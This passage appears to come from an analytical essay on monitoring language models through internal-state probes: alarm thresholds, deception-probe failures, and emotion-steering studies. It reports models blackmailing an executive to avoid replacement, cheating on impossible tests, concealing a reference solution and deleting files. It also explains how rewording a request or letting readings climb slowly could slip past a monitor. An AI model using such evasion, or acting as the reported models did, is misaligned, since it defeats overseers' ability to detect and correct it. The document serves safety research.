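| Body temperature | 36.3–37.3°C | 24 and 42–43°C | Too cold for activity, though not always fatal; proteins in nerve cells coagulate |

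A fever of 38.5°C is outside the usual range but may be useful. Bechtel and Bich judge that a rise of 1–2°C helps against infection and that a rise of 4–5°C does not. The brain's predictions do not change the temperature at which proteins coagulate, so the case against fixed set points does not apply to that limit. Horseman similarly places a set point inside a normal range, and the normal range inside a wider one from which the body can still recover. The limits that Ashby derived from survival correspond to this wider range.

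A probe's reading has no known breaking point of this kind. An engineer could still set a wide limit at the highest reading that any legitimate task produces, but that limit would be too high for most tasks. Capping a reading at a fixed value, which a later section covers, involves the same choice between a wide limit and a narrow one.

### One reading, two jobs

Suppose that a company uses one model both to write tragedies and to manage its servers, and monitors both jobs with a probe for desperation. In this invented example, readings from harmless sessions follow a bell curve for each job, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8 for tragedies, and a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for server work. A reading of 3.8 is slightly below average for a tragedy, but it is 5.6 standard deviations above average for server work, where someone should investigate the cause.

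The rule "pause if the reading exceeds 3" would interrupt about 89% of harmless tragedies. A threshold of 6.4 would interrupt almost none, but it would also ignore the server session at 3.8. The natural repair is to let the threshold vary:

alarm if reading > T(context)

Setting T three standard deviations above each mean gives 6.4 for tragedies and 2.5 for server work. In the earlier invented conversations, a threshold of 3 for programming and 6 for medical emergencies would catch the rigged tests (4.6) without interrupting the panicking parent (5.2), which no single threshold could do. The bomb instructions (0.9) would still go undetected.

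Something must now classify the context, which is the task internal-state rules were supposed to avoid. Suppose readings in dangerous server sessions have a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8. With the right threshold, the alarm catches 97% of them. If the classifier mistakes a random 5% of server sessions for fiction, the alarm still catches 92%. But a user who wants to evade the alarm will try to cause this mistake. They might ask for help with a play whose hero wipes a company's backups, and tell the model to run the commands for realism. If this wording reliably fools the classifier, the threshold rises to 6.4 and the alarm catches only about 0.1% of these sessions.

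However, T(context) reintroduces only part of the situation rule. A situation rule has to recognise harmful requests, which nobody can list in advance, but the classifier behind T(context) only has to distinguish kinds of work that give different readings when harmless. The alarm on server work could therefore still catch a form of sabotage that nobody had thought of.

The balance shifts as designers divide contexts more finely. If they gave every known harmful request a context of its own, they could set T so low there that the alarm always sounded, and so high everywhere else that it never did. The reading would then have no effect, and the result would be a situation rule with an unnecessary probe attached. For the reading to add anything, it has to separate harmful cases from harmless ones within the same context:

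P(high reading | harm, context) > P(high reading | no harm, context)

A company can also take the context from facts that a user cannot change by rewording a request, such as whether the model has permission to run commands on a server. If T is 2.5 whenever the model has that permission, calling the job a play no longer changes T. But about 97% of harmless tragedies written with the permission switched on would set off the alarm, so the company would have to switch the permission off for playwrights.

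### Learned baselines

A more flexible design would replace the list of contexts with a second model that predicts the reading from the conversation so far. The alarm would sound when the actual reading exceeded the prediction by some margin. This is closer to allostasis as Sterling describes it, and nobody has to draw the boundary between contexts such as tragedy and server work. But the second model is still classifying the context, though it outputs a number instead of a category. Its prediction depends on what the conversation appears to be about, so the user with the play can raise the prediction just as easily.

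Even when predictions are accurate, a high reading can be both predictable and dangerous. Writing a tragedy presumably raises the reading for desperation without making sabotage more likely. Repeated failure at a programming task also raises it, and in Anthropic's tests the model went on to cheat. A predictor trained on many such sessions would predict high readings after repeated failures, and would therefore treat them as acceptable when the risk was greatest. Similarly, the blood pressure of Sterling's schoolboys matches the predicted demand but still damages their arteries. To decide which high readings to excuse, designers have to judge which situations are dangerous, whether they do so when writing a rule or when choosing the training data.

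Usual readings are not always healthy either. A limit based on the typical blood pressure of eighteen-year-old American boys would allow a reading of 130. Similarly, a baseline learned from a model that often cheats after failing would classify the readings that accompany cheating as normal.

One kind of baseline avoids classification by comparing each reading only with the model's recent readings. Suppose the baseline starts at 1.0 and moves a tenth of the way towards the current reading on every turn, and the alarm sounds when the reading is more than 1.5 above it. A sudden jump from 1.0 to 3.8 sets off the alarm, even if the cause is a harmless change of task from server work to tragedy. But if the reading climbs slowly, by 0.1 a turn, the baseline follows and the gap never exceeds 1.0, so the alarm never sounds, however high the reading goes. Like the set point in Risvoll and colleagues'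 model, this baseline shifts in whatever direction it is pushed.

Adding a fixed outer limit of 6.4 would have stopped the climb on the 55th turn. The threshold for server work, 2.5, would have stopped it on the 16th, but only if something had correctly classified the session as server work.

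## Reading a model's internal state, and what the reading adds

In the last section, we took the reading for desperation as given and considered where to put the threshold. In practice, engineers have to build this reading from examples, and what it detects depends heavily on the examples they choose.

### From activations to a number

The usual starting point is two sets of texts that differ mainly in the property of interest. For deception, one set might hold a model's replies while it plays honest characters, and the other its replies while it plays deceptive ones. Engineers run both sets through the model and record the activations at one layer. The simplest direction is the difference between the two averages:

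d = mean of deceptive activations − mean of honest activations

The reading of a new activation a is its projection on that direction:

reading = (a · d) / |d|

Here a · d means multiplying the lists a and d entry by entry and adding the products, and |d| is the length of the vector d. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) used these formulas to build lie detectors for four language models.

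Suppose activations have three entries instead of thousands. The two honest examples are (1, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 0), which average (1, 1, 1). The two deceptive ones are (2, 2, 4) and (4, 2, 2), which average (3, 2, 3). The difference between the averages is d = (2, 1, 2), and its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The honest examples have readings of 2.0 and 1.3, and the deceptive ones both have 4.7. A new activation of (4, 2, 4) has a reading of (8 + 2 + 8)/3 = 6, well on the deceptive side.

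The main alternative is a logistic probe, which turns a weighted sum into an estimated probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for the deceptive examples and close to 0 for the honest ones. Weights of (4, 0, 0) with b = −6 would do fairly well here, giving p = 0.12 for both honest examples and at least 0.88 for the deceptive ones, but they ignore everything except the first entry. For the activation (1, 3, 4), p is 0.12, the same as for the honest examples, while the projection is 4.3, close to those of the deceptive examples. The four training examples aren't enough to determine which answer is right. Real activations often have more entries than there are training examples, so many directions will separate the two sets equally well, and some will be mostly unrelated to deception.

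A reply has many tokens, each with its own reading, and engineers need some way to combine them. This table compares three ways for two invented replies of five tokens:

| Token readings | Mean | Highest average of two neighbouring tokens | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 6, 5, 1 | 3 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 6, 1, 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 6 |

With a threshold of 4, the maximum sets off the alarm for both replies, the mean for neither, and the moving average only for the reply whose high readings last. The mean also depends on the reply's length. If the first reply had another 95 tokens with readings of 1, its mean would fall from 3 to 1.1 and the other two numbers would stay the same.

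### Information the model may not use

A probe can detect something that has no influence on what the model does. Suppose the third entry of an activation is high whenever the user writes in French, but nothing later in the model uses this entry. A probe could then identify French perfectly, yet changing the entry would not change the reply. High accuracy shows only that a probe can recover the information from the activations.

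Steering tests for influence. Researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is working, and compare what it does with what it does otherwise:

new activation = a + c × d/|d|

In the three-entry example, a push of c = 3 moves the honest average (1, 1, 1) onto the deceptive average (3, 2, 3). If the direction affects behaviour, the model should now deceive more often. Researchers also push along random directions for comparison, because any large enough disturbance can change a model's replies. Anthropic's experiment with the "desperate" pattern was a test of this general kind.

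Al Zami and colleagues steered Meta's Llama 3.3 70B through 27 scenarios that gave it an awkward fact and a reason to hide it. Steering along their role-play direction cut the average disclosure score from 0.48 to 0.20, where 1 is full disclosure. Two random directions had no such effect. Steering along a standard logistic probe's direction lowered the score by 0.09, with an interval that included zero, although the probe was excellent at ranking lies in a separate test. The experiment was small, with one answer per scenario and one AI judge. The steered replies also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so steering may have lowered disclosure by making the model talk like them.

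The evidential claim does not need a causal link, because a thermometer can give evidence of an infection without measuring its cause. But limiting a variable that has no influence on behaviour cannot make the model any safer, so the regulatory claim does need a causal link. Even a successful steering test shows only that shifting the model's internal state by a certain amount along a direction changes behaviour, and the state's own variation along that direction may be much smaller.

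### Deception probes

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the best-known deception probe. They gave the model the same simple factual statement as its reply to two different instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive one. They then trained a logistic probe to tell from the activations which instruction came first. They left out the last five tokens of the reply, so that the probe works on "The blue whale is the" before the sentence has become true or false. They wanted the probe to capture the intention to deceive instead of the content of a particular lie.

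The probe was trained on such simple texts, yet it did well on far more elaborate deception, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety tests. Researchers usually report such results as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the probe's AUROC as 0.96 to 0.999.

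Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work at the UK government's AI Security Institute and found, in *Did you lie?*, that the released code had set the threshold from single-token readings, although the probe scored each reply by its average reading. Correcting the threshold lowered the figure on role-play scenarios from 96% to 73.2%. It didn't change the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

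Other kinds of deception have been harder to detect. Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten datasets with Google's Gemma 2 9B. Its AUROC was 0.984 where the model had instructions to lie in a game, but 0.374 where a role put the model under pressure to deny facts it knew. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones. In one case, the model played a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged its truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. The probe may have been responding to the model's departure from what the role called for.

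Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes in different ways and found that the choice of honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of training facts accounted for 2.5%. Picking the best instructions for each dataset in hindsight raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. The best single probe across all ten datasets reached 0.721. They recommend that companies decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. That is sensible, but it again requires companies to list some dangers in advance.

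In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) looked for what such probes track instead of truth. One test asks for 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and compares the correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". The Goldowsky-Dill probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it rated the correct answer as more deceptive in about 83% of pairs. In another test, the researchers told the model to play a character, such as a flat-earther, and inserted either a true or a false answer as its reply. Here the AUROC was 0.438. A model playing a flat-earther arguably isn't deceiving anybody, so this result may matter less for a probe meant to detect intentions. That defence is less convincing for the arithmetic test, which involves no role-play.

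Better training examples fixed much of this. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions on which the instructions required the wrong answer, to separate obedience from truth, and their new probe scored 1.000 on the formatting test and 0.976 on the flat-earther test. However, they had chosen the examples with such failures in mind. On Gemma 4, an older probe scored almost perfectly on the formatting test and two similar ones but only 0.171 on the flat-earther test, so there are probably other misleading cues that nobody has identified.

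When a probe fails, the information is often still in the activations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play and tested it on two sets of insider-trading cases and one of deliberate underperformance. Its AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained directly on those three tasks, using only 100 directions taken from the role-play data, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The role-play probe had learned a direction that worked for role-play but less well for the other tasks.

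All these models lied because of their instructions. A model that learned to lie in training would be more worrying, and Cooney and colleagues built 13 of these. One learned that its user was a woman, chose feminine forms when translating her sentences into French, and denied knowing her gender when asked. On these models, a Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely above chance. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the readings still contained some signal that the threshold missed. Another AI model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only the cases where the hidden belief appeared in that reasoning.

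Cooney and colleagues find it plausible that lie detectors will be one useful tool among several, which they call the weak hope. They judge the strong hope, that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes, to be far out of reach. The weak hope is close to the evidential claim, and the results support that claim for the kinds of deception that resemble a probe's training data. But in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector with an overall AUROC of 0.98 flagged only 2% of a model's spontaneous lies at its working threshold, though those lies were subtle.

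### The situation or the model's own condition

A reading of a model's internal state can describe the situation ("this request is harmful") or what the model is doing with what it knows ("the model is deceiving the user"). A reading of the situation can make a useful alarm, but it is in effect a rule about situations that uses the model's understanding of the text to recognize them. The hope of covering dangers that nobody has listed depends more on readings of the model's own condition.

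A direction meant to detect lying can easily be detecting other features of the text instead, because the texts in which models lie usually differ from those in which they don't. Al Zami and colleagues examined cases in which Llama denied knowing the answers to hazardous questions, although earlier tests had shown that it knew them. A direction built from characters who feign ignorance caught 88% of these lies. But it also flagged 95% of honest denials, so it was mostly detecting the words of a denial.

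The researchers then compared only replies that consisted of the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." Three role-play directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, but random directions reached up to 0.733. The researchers built another direction by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It scored 0.793, above the random range. It also exceeded the random range on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were few lies to test. The questions still differed, which could explain the result.

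A stricter test passes the same transcripts through two models, the original Llama and a version trained to conceal the user's gender. A direction built inside the retrained model gave an AUROC of 0.861 on that model's activations and 0.629 on the original's. Since the text was the same, the gap must come from the models. A claim to read the model's own condition needs this kind of evidence, but there is little of it so far. Random directions reached 0.824 in the retrained Llama, and the same method failed on Mistral, with an AUROC of 0.440.

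### Rules that combine several readings

GAVEL, a system by Rozenfeld and colleagues, deliberately mixes both kinds of reading. Its 23 detectors track what they call cognitive elements, some of which are topics, such as taxation or electoral politics, while others are things the model does, such as making a threat, posing as a human or telling the user to send something. To train each detector, they collected 300 short texts, asked the model to revise each one while thinking about the element, and recorded the activations. A small neural network estimates, for every new token, the probability that each element is present.

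Rules join the elements with "and" and "or". The rule for a tax scam requires both a threat and the topic of taxation, so an ordinary question about tax does not trigger it. The rule for racist content requires that the model is creating content, that the topic is ethnic or racial identity, and that there is either a threat or hate speech. In the main tests, an element counted as present if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation. This makes the rules easy to check, but a user who asked for a villain's threatening speech and later for help with a tax return could satisfy the tax-scam rule. Checking a shorter stretch of the conversation would avoid some of these mistakes but miss scams that unfold slowly.

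GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 on nine kinds of misuse with Mistral 7B, and it flagged no more than 2% of harmless conversations on closely related topics. It flagged 0.8% of one set of harmless everyday conversations and 8.8% of another. An AI model wrote both the training texts and the misuse conversations, so real misuse may be harder to catch.

GAVEL's rules still have to name each kind of misuse, but it detects the kinds they name more reliably. OpenAI's GPT-4 did as well on plain conversations when it was given the text and a description of what to look for. When the researchers diluted the harmful content with harmless chatter, GPT-4 caught only 12% of the conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% of those about election interference, while GAVEL caught more than 85% in every category.

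### The information ceiling

GPT-4 had the conversation in front of it, and Mistral computes its activations from that same conversation. GPT-4 cannot have failed because the text lacked some information that the activations had. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, states the general point. Let O be everything the model has received up to the moment of the reading, A the activation, and Y the outcome, such as whether the model goes on to do harm. Fixed weights compute A from O, so A = f(O), and therefore:

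I(Y; A | O) = 0

The left side is the information that A gives about Y to someone who already knows O. It equals the uncertainty about Y given O, minus the uncertainty given both O and A:

I(Y; A | O) = H(Y | O) − H(Y | O, A)

Since O determines A, adding A changes nothing and the two terms are equal. Any alarm rule that uses A can be applied with O alone, by first computing the activations from the text. The best possible monitor of the text is therefore at least as good as the best possible monitor of the activations. This holds even when the model samples its tokens randomly, because the tokens already chosen are part of O, and a reading taken now does not reveal how later random choices will turn out. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) made a similar argument about grammar in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, showing that a model's representation of a sentence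 holds no more information about the sentence's parts of speech than the sentence itself does.

This argument bears on what a reading adds to the text. It doesn't affect the evidential claim, because that claim makes no comparison with someone who knows the whole context. There are several replies to the argument.

One is that real monitors have limited data and computing power. Suppose that a model does harm exactly when two yes/no features of its input differ, and that one entry of the activation records whether they differ. A monitor that can only add up weighted inputs and compare the sum with a threshold will classify at most three of the four combinations correctly from the input. From the activation it can classify all four. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to V, the set of prediction methods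 an observer can use:

usable information = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The terms are the smallest average prediction errors the observer can achieve without X and with it. If V contains every possible method, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. If V is more limited, computation on X can increase it. For example, an intercepted message in code contains the enemy's plans, but an observer who cannot break the code learns almost nothing until someone decrypts it. According to *Data Checklist* (2024), a feature creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. A model's activations are such features, since the model has already done much of the computation needed to interpret the text. In Gao's experiments, which a later section covers, activations improved detection over a text-based monitor in two of four settings.

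Reading a model's activations also takes little extra computation. The company is already running the model and only has to record what it computes, while an observer with only the text would have to run a copy. Gao found that recording one layer added no measurable delay to a single request, and GAVEL added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds that Mistral took per token. The reading is available before the model writes its next word or carries out its next action, whereas a monitor that examines the finished output has to wait. A monitor that reads only the prompt can be just as early.

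Sometimes the observer does not have all of O. An outside auditor may see a chatbot's replies but not the company's confidential instructions to it. The activations depend on those instructions, so reading them can give the auditor information that no amount of computing power could extract from the visible text. Gao accepts this, and asks anyone who claims such an advantage to state what the observer was missing. The advantage disappears if the company hands over the instructions.

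The equation also assumes one known set of weights. Suppose, in an invented case, that a company has received one of two models and doesn't know which. Given the same prompt, one of them deletes the backups and the other does not, and their activations differ. If both are equally likely, the prompt leaves one full bit of uncertainty about the outcome, and the reading removes it:

I(Y; A | O) = 1 bit

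Once the observer also knows the weights, the figure is zero again. But an observer can have the weights file without knowing how the model will behave, and the practical way to find out is to run it. The two versions of Llama that processed the same transcripts are a real example of different states in the same situation. Models in different states can still behave the same way, as Haralambiev's two hostile models showed.

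All of these replies support the evidential claim. Because computing power is limited and readings are inexpensive, a reading is worth having even for a company that holds the complete text. When the observer lacks context or doesn't know the weights, the reading can also carry information that the observer could not have extracted from the text at all. Most of the replies are irrelevant to the definitional claim, since a model does not become safer because its monitor gets a faster computer or its auditor gets to see the instructions. The case of the two models comes closest to supporting that claim. The prompt is the same and only one of the models is dangerous, so a definition of safety cannot refer to the situation alone. But that model is dangerous because it deletes the backups, and its reading matters only as a sign that it will.

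## Emotion-related activations that change the rate of misconduct

Deception probes mostly detect lies that resemble their training data. A measure of a state such as desperation might be more widely useful, because the state can arise in any kind of task. The most detailed evidence on such states comes from Anthropic's April 2026 study of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers tested whether shifting emotion-related activations changes how often the model blackmails and cheats. The study leaves open whether the model feels anything, and the case for thresholds does not depend on the answer.

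### How the researchers built and checked the readings

For each of the 171 emotion words, the researchers had Claude write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character experiences the emotion, about 205,000 stories in all. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged each story's activations from the 50th token onward, when the emotion should be apparent. Each emotion's direction is the average for its stories minus the average over all the emotions, so it is a difference between averages, like the deception direction.

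The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being fiction. Some readings still varied for reasons unrelated to emotion, so the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the main directions in which these varied, and removed those components from the emotion directions. They acknowledge that details of the stories probably still affect the result.

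The directions passed several simple checks. In a large collection of other documents, each direction's readings were highest on passages that illustrated its emotion. The "desperate" direction made words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely as the model's next word. Readings also rose for prompts that implied an emotion without naming it, such as a message from someone with no savings and an eviction notice.

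A direction that merely responded to typical vocabulary might pass all these checks, so the researchers varied only the number in the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". They took the reading at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" reading rose and the "calm" reading fell.

In another version, a cheerful user says they feel great after taking the drug and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" reading was higher for a dose of 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, but only in the later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message. The user expresses no fear, so the reading must reflect the danger the model inferred.

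### Blackmail and cheating

In the blackmail test mentioned earlier, the model plays an email assistant and learns from company emails that the executive in charge of replacing it is having an affair. Anthropic reports that an early, unreleased snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released model rarely does so.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model toward "desperate" and away from "calm" raised its rate of misconduct from 22% to 72%, and that steering it the opposite way reduced the rate to 0%.

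The cheating test uses programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution can meet. In one, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then wrote a shortcut based on a mathematical property that all the test lists shared, which passed the tests but would not work for lists in general. Across similar tasks, strengthening the "desperate" activation increased cheating, and strengthening the "calm" activation reduced it.

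These results support the regulatory claim because the researchers intervened on the activations. In this snapshot of the model, increasing "calm" activation reduced blackmail and cheating. The evidence is limited to these two kinds of misconduct, in tests designed to put the model under pressure.

The text that accompanied the cheating varied with which emotion direction the researchers changed. Weakening "calm" produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, in some cases with the composed reasoning mentioned earlier. A threshold on the "desperate" activation could have caught those cases, which a monitor looking for signs of stress in the text would have missed.

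This is weaker evidence for monitoring ordinary use than it may seem. Steering adds something to the activations that the model did not compute from the text, so there is no reason to expect it to show in the text. Without steering, the information ceiling described earlier applies. The result also leaves open whether high readings often accompany calm prose in normal operation.

Some evidence on that question comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In its system card, the document that accompanies a model's release, Anthropic compared emotion probe readings with another model's scores for the emotion expressed in the replies. The correlations were between 0.18 and 0.46, so the two often diverged. In one reply, Mythos Preview described "something that functions like resistance" but not exactly distress. The reply scored low for expressed emotion, but the readings for depression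 were two standard deviations above their mean. The model may have had a state that it did not express, or the probe may have responded to the sentence's topic.

### Limits on both sides

The rule "pause if this reading exceeds 3" has only an upper limit. Blood sugar has a lower one as well, and some emotion readings may need both. When the researchers weakened "nervous" in Sonnet 4.5, blackmail became more common, as though the model had lost a hesitation that normally held it back. A rule for such a variable would take this form, with L and U as the lower and upper limits:

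act if reading < L or reading > U

Moderately strengthening the "anger" activation increased blackmail, but at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. A designer who counted only blackmail would miss this other harm and might conclude that extreme "anger" was safe.

Mythos Preview showed a similar pattern with a direction that Anthropic labels "unsafe and risky code". In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Strengthening the direction made it stop and refuse, while weakening it made the model do the task by ordinary means without considering the search. In some other settings, moderate strengthening made misconduct more common and greater strengthening made it less common. The middle values were the most dangerous in those settings, whereas body temperature is safest in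 the middle. Keeping the direction's activation within a moderate range could therefore hold the model where it does the most harm.

The safe side of a variable can also depend on the type of misconduct. Anthropic took real programming sessions in which Mythos Preview had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each session off just before the destructive step and let an early version of the model continue under steering. Strengthening the "peaceful" and "relaxed" activations reduced the model's deliberation and made destructive actions more common. Strengthening "frustration" and "paranoia" had the opposite effect.

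| Change | Model | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| More "desperate" | Sonnet 4.5 | More blackmail and cheating |
| More "calm" | Sonnet 4.5 | Less blackmail and cheating |
| Less "nervous" | Sonnet 4.5 | More blackmail |
| Moderately more "anger" | Sonnet 4.5 | More blackmail |
| Much more "anger" | Sonnet 4.5 | Exposure of the affair to the whole company |
| More "peaceful" or "relaxed" | Mythos Preview | More destructive actions |
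| More "frustration" or "paranoia" | Mythos Preview | Fewer destructive actions |

Steering towards tranquil emotions made one model less likely to blackmail and another more likely to destroy data. Differences between the models probably don't fully explain this, because in Mythos Preview too the "desperate" reading rose before some instances of cheating. A more likely explanation is that a model cheats when it is under pressure and deletes files when nothing makes it hesitate. If so, a company that kept the "calm" reading high to prevent cheating might get more careless deletions.

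Adding limits also adds false alarms. If each of the 171 readings had an upper and a lower limit that together flagged 2% of harmless sessions, and the readings varied independently, about 97% of harmless sessions (1 − 0.98¹⁷¹) would set off at least one alarm. The true figure would be lower because related emotions have similar directions. Two dimensions, roughly pleasantness and intensity, account for about 41% of the variation among the 171 directions. Even so, a company would have to pick a few readings to watch, so it would need to know which kinds of misconduct it was worried about.

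### No persistent emotional state

Anthropic's researchers found no emotional state in Sonnet 4.5 that persists, as a fever does, when the conversation changes topic. The emotion-related activations mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current phrase or the one about to follow. While the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions, and they may return to the assistant's when the story ends. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" activation spiked as the model reasoned that "only 7 minutes remain" and returned to normal once the model went back to routine emails.

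The model still has access to earlier events through the text and the activations it computed for earlier tokens. In one experiment, a user wrote that their ten-year marriage had been either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then described the same anniversary party in the same words. In the later layers, the "happy" reading differed between the two versions throughout the shared description, and the difference was large just before the reply. The model can thus reconstruct an emotional context when it is relevant, without maintaining a persistent level of desperation.

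Readings can still stay high for a long time if the trouble continues. In one session, a tool that Mythos Preview needed returned no output, and the model tried 847 times to work around the fault. The "desperate" reading rose gradually over these attempts. To show the trend, Anthropic averaged the readings over 2,000 tokens at a time. An alarm for prolonged strain would need similar averaging, or a running total like the measure of load described earlier, because the monitor has to keep track of past readings.

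It is also risky to treat a return to normal as recovery. Sonnet 4.5's "desperate" reading left its usual range, then fell back because the model had passed the tests by cheating with a shortcut. A monitor that checked the reading only at the end of the session would miss the cheating.

### Readings as an early warning

Anthropic proposes taking emotion readings during training or use and examining the model's output more closely when desperation or panic spikes, because such a signal is more general than a list of bad behaviours. *How Emotions Affect LLMs*, from the Luo Lab, a neuroscience group at Stanford, similarly suggests that a kind of psychiatric monitoring could be useful for language models.

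The same generality causes false alarms. The "desperate" reading also responds to other people's desperate emails. The "angry" reading rose when a user wanted help getting more engagement from young, lower-income people with high-spending habits. In that case, the high reading accompanied the model's recognition that the request was harmful, which a safety team would want.

An alarm could exclude much of the user's emotion by using only readings from the colon before the reply and from the reply itself. In eight conversations where the user's emotion differed from the one suited to the reply, readings at the end of the user's message had a correlation of only 0.11 with readings at the colon. Readings at the colon also predicted the emotion of the reply better than readings at the end of the user's message did, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.59 respectively. The alarm would still go off in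 a conversation about an overdose, where a worried reply is appropriate, because the "afraid" reading rose at the colon.

The steering experiments cannot show how well such an alarm would work, because an alarm relies on how readings vary without steering. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 sessions have a high "desperate" reading, and that the model cheats in 2% of these and 1% of the rest. Cheating is twice as likely in sessions with high readings, so the evidential claim is true. But the alarm catches only 20 of the 110 sessions with cheating and interrupts 980 honest ones.

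Anthropic's researchers compared natural readings with the effects of steering on the model's preferences. They had Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of 64 activities and scored each activity by how often the model chose it. The "blissful" reading correlated with these scores (r = 0.71), and steering with "blissful" raised them. Across 35 emotions, the size of the steering effect closely followed the strength of the correlation between natural readings and scores (r = 0.85). This makes it more plausible that natural readings can carry useful information about behaviour, but choosing between two listed activities is very different from deciding to blackmail someone.

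The Mythos Preview system card has the closest comparison for misconduct. In sessions without steering, Anthropic compared the steps before a destructive action with the steps before the model stopped to think in otherwise similar sessions. On average, readings for positive emotions were higher before the destructive actions and readings for negative emotions were lower, which matches the steering results. Desperation would therefore have been the wrong emotion to monitor. The difference in averages supports the evidential claim, but it does not show how much the two groups overlap, which would determine the false-alarm rate.

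Anthropic has since used emotion readings mainly to search training records. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes for emotions and other concerns on every transcript during most of the later stages of training. A Claude model grouped and filtered the highest-scoring transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying ones. A probe for "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a session in which the model had found the reference solution to its task in the project's history and used it without mentioning this in its final report.

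That case supports the argument about generality, since few people would have listed boredom as a warning sign for cheating. But when many probes run over many transcripts, some will flag misconduct by chance, so one success does not show that boredom predicts cheating. False alarms also matter less in this kind of search, because each one takes only a little time to review and interrupts no user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes a different approach to analyzing the model's internals for safety. An AI investigator read short plain-language descriptions that another system had generated from the activations.

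Small differences in wording can also change the readings. In interviews described in *Fable and Mythos Model Welfare*, Mythos 5's readings showed more joy and tranquility, and less sadness and fear, when the question came with a greeting from Anthropic's model welfare team. A threshold set using prompts with one introduction might not work for prompts with a different one.

### Emotions or situations

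Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outside researchers cannot repeat these measurements on it, and critics have had to work from the published results. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Anthropic found representations of emotion concepts, not functional emotions. They write that human emotions have no consistent signature in the brain, and that they reorganise attention and motivation for as long as an episode lasts. An alarm based on these representations would not need them to have either feature. A consistent signature would be an advantage, because a threshold is useful only if the same reading means roughly the same thing each time.

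*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) makes a criticism that bears more directly on monitoring. It suggests that the model may represent features of its situation, such as how few options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so directions built from emotional stories would partly pick up those features. The "desperate" direction might then mean something like "no acceptable path left", and its reading would fall once the model found a path, even a dishonest one.

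Some of Peiris's evidence is suggestive. Steering with "paranoia", an emotion, and with "perfectionist", a personality trait, both reduced destructive actions, which would make sense if each made the model treat its situation as risky. Other evidence is less convincing. In one session, Mythos Preview's "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds this hard to reconcile with functional emotions because the model had achieved nothing, but a person who wrongly believed they had finished a proof would also be satisfied.

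If Peiris is right, a reading for "desperate" could still be a good alarm, because having no acceptable path left can happen in any task. The greater danger is that some harmful states may not affect emotion readings at all. Suppose that concealment has its own direction, and that an activation moves a distance c along it. An emotion reading then changes by:

change in reading = c × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two directions. For "unsafe and risky code", the cosine with the most similar emotion directions was about 0.13, so a move of 10 along that direction would change those emotion readings by about 1.3. At a right angle the cosine is zero, so no move along the concealment direction would change the emotion reading.

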